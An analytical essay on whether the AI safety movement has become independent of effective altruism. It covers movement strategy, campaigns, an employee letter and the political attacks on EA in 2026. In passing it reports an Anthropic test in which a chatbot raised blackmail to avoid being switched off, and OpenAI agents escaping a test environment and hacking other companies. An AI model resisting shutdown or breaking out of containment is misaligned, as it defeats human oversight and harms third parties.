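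He also assumes diminishing returns to growth, which amounts to raising the K and L part to a power below 1. If that power were 0.5, for example, 10% more money and labour would raise V by only about 5%. Since he expects billions of dollars in new donations from AI company shareholders, he thinks EA should now care more about its culture than its size.

The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. If it took EA's donors and recruits without EA's habits of thought, it would have a large K and L but a smaller A. But the formula doesn't show how hard it is to improve a culture by 10%, or that EA's culture is the one AI safety needs. MacAskill said he wasn't an economist and hoped somebody would offer a better model.

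### What both sides may lose

The essayist who described the "tidal wave" of people dropping the EA label thought that this split was already well under way. He wrote that prominent people in EA had come to believe that its ideas had served their purpose by drawing attention to AI and were now a burden. He accepted that labels put off useful allies and that people often have to compromise to get results. But he worried that organisations that seek influence to prevent a catastrophe may forget that goal and keep seeking influence anyway.

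His main example is a retreat of about 25 people, held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, when before 2023 he would have expected about 70%. They responded to a talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate more) with polite nods and some mild offence. He calls this account fictionalised, so the numbers are only his impression. He also reports meeting graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed unaware that anyone thought AI might threaten humanity's existence. He writes that the course's most accessible reading on AI risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy first.

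One reader distinguished three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep putting off using its influence in order to gain a little more. Its values might change gradually as it hired people for their connections and its most committed staff left. Or people might keep seeking their colleagues' respect as they moved from EA circles, where people admire modest living and worry about extinction, into politics, where people admire work on whatever is in the news. The reader guessed that this last kind of drift was the most common.

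Historical spin-offs dropped whatever put off the people they wanted to recruit, and the essay describes AI safety dropping EA's moral language for the same reason. In 2023 a commenter on Barnes's post warned that EAs who struggled to find jobs were likely to move into AI because the money was there, without being convinced by the arguments. Spillover theory would count such people as shared personnel, but they might bring little of EA with them, which is another reason to expect EA's influence to fade.

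Cause prioritisation seems most at risk, at least in the broad form that compares AI with malaria or factory farming. The essayist reads 80,000 Hours' turn to AI as an announcement that the comparison is over. Koehler's memo is evidence that he overstates this, because her team still teaches people to make such comparisons. AI safety researchers also still have to prioritise, though only among projects in their own field. But someone who compares only AI projects has no way of discovering that a different problem has become more urgent.

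Separation would be a real loss to EA and perhaps to the world, but it could make AI safety more durable. People who simply think AI is dangerous would probably stay even when the field was no longer neglected.

By October 2025, when MacAskill wrote *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, much of the separation he had proposed two years earlier had happened. He found that many people heavily involved in AI safety now thought of EA as a "legacy movement" that could be allowed to fade. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed instead that EA take on questions about AGI that AI safety usually leaves out, including AI-assisted coups, the governance of space and how AI might help people reason and cooperate.

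He wanted at least 30% of introductory teaching to cover topics outside AI safety, pandemic prevention, animal welfare and global health, and about half of online discussion to concern the transition to a world with AGI. He also wanted perhaps 15% of EAs to work mainly on the new topics for now, rising to 30% or more. He thinks too few people do this work because it has almost none of the training programmes that supply people to AI safety.

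He also doubted that campus organisers should replace EA groups with AI safety groups. If a typical member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing, a student recruited in 2025 would begin in 2028. By his median forecast, that leaves only a few years of useful work before AGI, and almost none if AGI comes sooner. Questions about how to govern a world with AGI would still matter then. The best counterargument he had heard was that interest in AI safety is booming and EA groups are less able to take advantage of that. He found this strong, and suggested having both kinds of group where possible, with some shared events. *Why EA community building* reaches a similar position for different reasons, arguing that AI safety groups attract students who would not be drawn in by the question of how to do the most good, and that either kind of group will wither if all the best organisers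 choose the other.

The reaction to the essay was mixed. Laing thought MacAskill had confused a lull in ideas with decline, and listed achievements such as the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill replied that the question for EA is whether it is doing the *most* good, and that movements often lose much of their effect by getting stuck on old priorities. Another reader, who had begun putting more time into an ethical humanist society instead, thought EA's real weakness was honouring thinkers and donors but neglecting organisers.

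MacAskill writes that a great deal of EA-style analysis of AI still goes on, but in person, in private chat channels and in unpublished documents. Experienced people he spoke to about the essay expressed an "intense love of EA" and said they were simply busy. Some people who seem to have abandoned EA ideas may therefore have only stopped discussing them in public.

### The dispute over a mass movement

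Most of these writers ask which movement AI safety should belong to. Leicht objects to building any popular movement around it. He wrote two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book meant to win over the general public.

Leicht's central argument is that a movement cannot easily change its demands, while useful AI policy changes quickly. Supporters rally around a specific demand and tend to see any change to it as betrayal. If campaigners had organised around halting development at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used for training, he thinks their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because people could see whether deaths were falling. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to justify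 similar changes because the risk of extinction cannot be observed in that way.

He also expected other concerns to take over the movement, because most people who would join a campaign against AI care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and demands about these are easier to explain. Even a movement that kept its focus on AI safety could harm existing support. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, he argued, because the opposition looked spontaneous. Once opponents can trace public anger to a few donors, politicians may stop believing that any of it is genuine.

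Research on protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if the public can tell them apart, and in AI safety both kinds of group might well share funders. He would prefer a variety of narrow groups that each speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

One reader told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about a danger to their families. Leicht answered that he did not object to people who wanted to get involved, only to insiders creating a movement as a strategy.

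Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, is the fullest case for the other side ("normies" are ordinary people outside the field). It argues that AI safety experts chose to deal privately with researchers, executives and officials, and so left public anger about AI to populists and lobbyists. It draws on *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a survey of 17 AI safety experts, whose most common complaints were that the field relied too much on theoretical argument and was too insular. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said in the survey that outsiders struggle to trust the stated motives of people whose actions look the same as deliberate power-seeking.

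Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups will shape what it does. He would build the movement around jobs, surveillance and children. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

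Both sides accept that the public ranks existential risk low among its worries about AI. A 2025 Seismic poll found it at the bottom in every demographic group. Leicht infers that a broad coalition would push the issue aside, while McCoy and Sherman infer that it will never get onto the agenda without one. The history of spin-offs partly supports Leicht's view, since new allies changed the aims of more than one of these movements. But his alternative has a similar weakness, because a youth group that campaigns against abusive images has no particular reason to stay interested in extinction risk.

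Sherman's career lends some support to Leicht's fear of guilt by association. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down. One reader of the article objected that it confused AI safety with the much broader subject of AI governance, and another warned that a left-wing coalition could not move a right-wing administration.

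The backgrounds of the people who want a mass movement matter more to the question of independence than who is right. Sherman worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* in 2023. McCoy uses the language of left-wing organising. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the race to build more powerful AI, began in environmental policy, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. None of the three seems to have needed EA to become convinced, and Yudkowsky, who influenced Sherman, comes from the rationalist community. They are a few prominent examples, but one would expect newcomers like these if the movement were acquiring its own recruits.

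### Which EA ideas survive

Several EA ideas are still common in writing about AI safety:

- Neglectedness. People now use it mainly to choose between problems within AI. The summary of an interview published in 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, calls the personality that companies give their models one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future. MacAskill also credits early work on AI control and information security to people who noticed something important that almost nobody was doing.
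- Attention to the worst outcomes. Sherman puts extinction first even though his audience doesn't. This isn't distinctively EA, since Yudkowsky held the same view before EA existed.
- A demand for evidence before acting. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, complained to Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work.

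Others have faded or gone:

- Openness to any cause. David Manheim observed in 2023 that many supposed EAs in AI safety had never accepted it and were simply worried about a threat in the near future.
- Longtermism as the reason to act. In 2022 the grantmaker Claire Zabel urged recruiters to talk more about existential risk and less about EA and longtermism. MacAskill, who did much to popularise longtermism, now thinks a common-sense concern for future generations is enough.
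- Concern for animals. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained under Barnes's post that AI safety considered only human interests and ignored some 70,000 other species of vertebrates.
- Personal giving. If the essayist's impression of the retreat is fair, a talk on donating much of one's salary now gets about the same response from such a group as from strangers.

Nearly all these examples come from people who know EA well, so they probably overstate how much of EA has survived. A list drawn from the internal documents of company safety teams might be shorter.

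The campaigners have also brought in ideas that conflict with EA's. McCoy cites a community-organising principle that a campaign should put the people most affected at its centre because they will fight hardest. EAs normally start from how large and neglected a problem is, and often end up helping people who can't fight at all, such as future generations. De Simone learned from climate campaigning not to trust industry, while many EAs have taken jobs at AI companies in the hope of improving them.

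Ideas have moved from AI safety into EA as well. A co-founder of an AI start-up complained on the EA Forum that many EA circles now treat slowing down AI as part of being an EA. A prominent member had publicly called the co-founder a "sellout and traitor" for starting the company. Others on the forum thought the insult unreasonable, and one said its author did not speak for the movement.

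## Campaigns, coalitions and political attacks

In 2026 AI safety groups paid video creators, joined a coalition with unions and churches, and helped staff at AI companies publish a joint letter. In September the Trump administration began attacking EA by name, largely to discredit warnings about AI. The campaigns are evidence of how much support AI safety can find outside EA, and the attacks tested whether that support would last once ties to EA became a liability.

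### PauseAI, ControlAI and the video creators

PauseAI is the closest thing AI safety has to a conventional protest group. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. Its volunteers demonstrate outside AI companies' offices and lobby politicians for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI US, a sister organisation, has a more obvious link to EA because its director, Holly Elmore, came from Rethink Priorities, though one of its organisers, Felix de Simone, came from environmental policy.

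Nobody seems to have counted how many of PauseAI's volunteers have EA ties. Its money probably doesn't come from Open Philanthropy, EA's largest donor, since the December 2024 forum post on funding listed political campaigns among the work the funder would not support. Some of PauseAI's smaller donors may well be EAs.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, relies more on paying to reach an audience. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The newspaper didn't report who gave ControlAI the money,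 so it is unclear whether the group depends on EA's donors.

Video views are weak evidence of support. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he took warnings about AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Another creator, Drew Spartz, said his video about an Anthropic test, in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing people to stop them switching it off, flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then drew 10 million views. Some of those viewers presumably wanted a good story and don't intend to join a campaign.

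The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. That would be $1.2 million a year, less than 0.1% of the about $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. For most of the past decade, the movement's donors tried mainly to persuade universities, think tanks and government.

The video creators seem to come from outside EA. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Most of the dozen or so fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and seven were women, whereas most respondents to the EA Survey are men. One fellow, Kenyan-born Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs, and her audience is about 70% women. It is not yet possible to tell whether such creators will return to extinction risk after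 the funding ends.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

A letter in July brought in people with far more influence over AI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI systems that do AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

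Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, later pointed out that Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Some of the organising money may therefore come from Tallinn and Buterin. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the final letter.

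akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on launch day as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted a rough estimate based on LinkedIn staff figures. It put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

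Nobody has published a count of signatories with EA ties. Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, has one because he used to work at Open Philanthropy. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025, has no obvious one. The list also includes recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, and it is very unlikely that all of them had EA ties. Some of the 601 who worked elsewhere have EA ties too, and nobody can check the anonymous ones.

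The wording helps to explain why people with very different views signed. Mowshowitz pointed out that the organisers asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, chose the word "pacing" over "pause", and did not say how bad the danger might be. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and thought survival required coordinating to slow down. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and promised his accelerationist followers that he would fight a permanent pause.

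Nate Soares of MIRI thought the organisers had given up too much precision for this breadth. He objected that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity, and that readers would assume the first. Several of the historical spin-offs also gave up precision for breadth.

The case for the letter also needs no EA premises. Someone who has never heard of longtermism or neglectedness can worry that AI research will advance faster than people can control it. The letter is therefore good evidence that the ideas are independent of EA, but weaker evidence of the signers' commitment. Signing took little effort, and Anthropic's employees risked little by adding their names below their chief executive's.

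### Allies with their own reasons

In March 2026 a much broader group endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute signed it, alongside unions, religious bodies, parents' groups and a conservative think tank. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing".

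That is too generous. The newspaper observed that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and their practical demands differ. In the table below, the concerns listed for the unions, religious bodies and family groups are inferred from the work such groups usually do.

| Allies | Examples | Main concerns | What they share with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Jobs, and how employers use AI | Holding companies accountable |
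| Religious bodies | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | Human dignity and authority over machines | Human control of AI |
| Child-safety and family groups | Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation, Institute for Family Studies | Harm to children and family life | Holding companies accountable |
| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson | Jobs, child safety, traditional values, the power of technology companies | Slower development, but not cooperation with China |
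| Socialist left | Bernie Sanders | Public control over powerful companies | A pause, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China |
| Opponents of data centres | Local campaigns | Noise, electricity bills, the environment | Little beyond some of the same opponents |

Sanders shares most of the campaigners' aims. In September he and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, and Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* compared their demands. Sanders wanted an immediate pause until scientists had established safety rules, a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans in every field, and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but he wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. Cutting China off would be very hard to combine with Sanders's proposed treaty or with the international effort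 that the company employees requested.

Opponents of data centres are further away still. In the November midterm elections, voters in ten states decided local and state questions about data centres. They backed restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The centre warned that companies could build elsewhere and that AI could keep improving through better algorithms even without new data centres. The results fit Leicht's prediction that more familiar concerns would take over a popular movement.

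The allies strengthen AI safety's position on the test of outside support. The American Federation of Teachers has its own members and dues, and would keep lobbying about AI if every EA donor disappeared, though probably about AI in classrooms. If the AI safety groups closed, these organisations might well keep opposing AI companies with no one among them mainly concerned about a global catastrophe.

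### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hostility to EA began to rise before the autumn. *Misanthropic Altruism*, published in Compact in July, criticised many EAs for renouncing the name after Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall while keeping the ideas. The subject reached national politics after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had signed the July letter and had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

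Conservative accounts on X then began asking whether somebody had organised the warnings. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, describes how one of them, Kevin Bass, "followed the money" to nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The label "effective altruism" kept turning up.

The administration adopted the theme within a week. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the push for AI safety the product of a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump called the fears of AI a hoax. Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treated the posts as part of a deliberate campaign. An older quarrel lay behind the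 posts, over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for some purposes.

A memo attacking EA began to circulate in the White House during the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, identified its author only as a Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House. The adviser's name has not become public. AFP later called it a "White House memo", which correctly describes where it circulated but misleadingly suggests that someone who worked there wrote it.

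The memo's author claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put Amodei among the people who built EA's network. The first claim is partly true, since EA's donors paid for much of the field's training and early institutions. The second is exaggerated. AFP describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days, but he founded none of its main organisations. He does have a family connection to EA through his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who is married to Karnofsky.

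The memo's most quoted charge is that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. EAs generally value a foreigner's life as much as a compatriot's, not more. Some work on shrimp welfare, but respondents to the 2024 EA Survey would on average have given more to people alive today than to animals, and they were divided over the importance of the far future. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without linking any of them to Amodei.

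Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued in The Free Press that EA is the ideological force behind AI safety and that EAs want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to a summary in The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper. He used Bankman-Fried, who promised to spend his fortune protecting humanity and then went to prison for fraud, as a warning that such promises can hide self-interest.

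The comparison is a fair reason to examine donors' motives, but it is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. If the summary is accurate, Sankar is also wrong about where the idea came from, because the worry about AI is older than EA. Palantir sells AI software to the US military, so Sankar's own interests deserve the same scrutiny.

### What the Stanford Review found

The most detailed attempt to trace the connections appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded in 1987 by Peter Thiel, who later became an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Its writers alleged a "premeditated effort" by EAs to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. They cited the July letter, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Coxon's resignation.

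| Claim | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 1,300 employees signed the letter on 28 July | akrolsmir's copy has 1,134 that day. Axios reported more than 1,200 two days later |
| The letter called on the government to slow AI down | It asked for tools that would make pacing possible |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight has EA ties | Well supported. He has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and was a director at Longview in 2024–25 |
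| Longview took $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Even if so, Hedley arrived more than a year after FTX collapsed |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight has an EA tie through the Roots of Progress Institute | Weak. Its founder, Jason Crawford, promotes faster technological progress and has often debated EAs. Adler spent about four years at OpenAI, which the article leaves out |
| Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | He was one of several founders of the institute, and Max Tegmark is its president |
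| The heads of METR and Redwood come from EA | Largely right. METR's Beth Barnes founded an EA student society, and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris has long-standing EA links |
| Coxon planned his announcement with the press | Probably true. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before he posted |

The most important ties are real, although accounts of them contain several mistakes. But the ties don't by themselves show a coordinated plan. EA-linked donors have supplied most of the field's philanthropic money, so almost any group of AI safety nonprofits would have EA connections, whether or not anyone had coordinated them.

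The article finds EA ties for all seven people it traces at Guidelight, METR and Redwood, but this pattern proves little. Suppose 80% of people in such jobs have some EA tie. The chance that seven unconnected people would all have one is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The article counts forum accounts, past employers, spouses and former partners as ties, and if that loose definition covers 95% of people in the field, the chance is about 70%. These assumed shares are illustrative, but seven out of seven would be unremarkable under either.

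The timing also fits other explanations. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI. OpenAI's agents caused the incident and OpenAI helped with the letter's wording, yet its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. EAs could have arranged OpenAI's part only if they controlled a company that includes some of their main opponents.

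The article presents no evidence of a premeditated campaign, such as a plan or draft dated before 21 July. It supports a weaker claim, that people who already knew one another, many of them through EA, were ready to make use of a shocking event. Trade unions and environmental groups do the same after an industrial accident. Coxon's arrangement with a newspaper is also ordinary for someone who resigns in protest.

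### The replies

Anthropic's leaders mostly responded by denying an EA identity. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei as saying in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". They also quote Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, as saying that EA is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said he isn't a member.

These denials describe how Anthropic's leaders see themselves now, not how the company began. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors, and Scribner cites a *Time* report of deep EA ties among the company's first staff and funders. A company can outgrow such ties, much as A.A. outgrew the Oxford Group. Anthropic's leaders could have said more plainly that EAs helped to start the company and that most of its thousands of employees have probably never taken part in EA.

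Others replied that worry about AI extends far beyond EA. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, Fortune, 2026), critics describe the attacks as a distraction from public concern. They cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls that the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned about superior machines in the 1950s. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Texas Public Radio named among the best-known people now warning of catastrophe, helped found modern AI and reached his view without EA.

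Some of the most useful replies came from people who dislike EA. *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, in Talking Points Memo, calls EA's popular ideas absurd and expresses unease that so many people warning about AI hold them. But it adds that the absurdity of those ideas can't show that "AI is fine". *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, attacks EA from the left for giving very rich people a moral excuse to pursue wealth and power.

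Another conservative argument doesn't depend on EA. According to Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, the leading AI companies want rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. This argument deserves a serious answer, because companies do sometimes benefit from regulation they ask for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns about AI risk, denied that safety advocates were raising the alarm to help the companies, but admitted that many in the movement risked becoming "too cozy" with them. AI safety could have this problem of dependence on industry even if it were fully independent of EA.

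### What the association cost

The attacks don't seem to have pushed any AI safety group to drop the EA label, mainly because few were using it. None of the ten prominent organisations whose early funding is on record has "effective altruism" in its name. Anthropic's denials, AI safety workers' drift away from the EA label, and the renunciations after FTX all began before September 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by trying to explain itself better. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that people were "curious to learn about us now".

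Individuals may have reacted differently from organisations. In 2024, many EAs already felt uneasy telling others they were involved, and no public record would show a researcher removing an EA fellowship from her CV in October 2026. Dropping the EA name after an attack would also be weak evidence of independence, since her employer's funding would stay the same.

Public support for AI safety doesn't appear to have fallen. Forlini and Nolan observed that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. In the November elections, candidates backed by Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that supports regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. One poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more voters named corruption, the cost of living and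 other issues.

None of this isolates the effect of the attacks. In the same weeks, Coxon resigned, there were further disclosures about AI agents misbehaving, and several chief executives issued warnings. Any of these could have raised concern enough to hide a loss of support caused by the attacks. The Center for AI Safety was also cautious about how far AI had influenced the results for Congress, and a vote for a candidate who opposes data centres isn't necessarily a vote for AI safety.

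The allies are better evidence, because they had a clear chance to leave. Bannon appeared with Sanders in the same month that the Pentagon attacked EA, and he belongs to the political movement the memo's author was writing for. He had never relied on EA, so he could oppose AI companies without defending it. This roughly fits the idea that allies with their own reasons are unlikely to leave when EA is attacked.

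The damage was clearest in relations with the administration. Months before the memo, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Curi and Caputo thought the new attacks could worry investors ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Safety groups that need federal officials' cooperation now have to explain a connection that some of them barely have. Leicht had warned that politicians would stop believing in public anger once opponents could trace it to a few donors. Opponents have since done so, but the politicians who dismissed the anger were mostly opposed to regulation already.

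AI safety has reputational problems unrelated to EA. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the language of "doomers". A blog under the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Opponents could use such an incident against the movement even if it had no EA donors.
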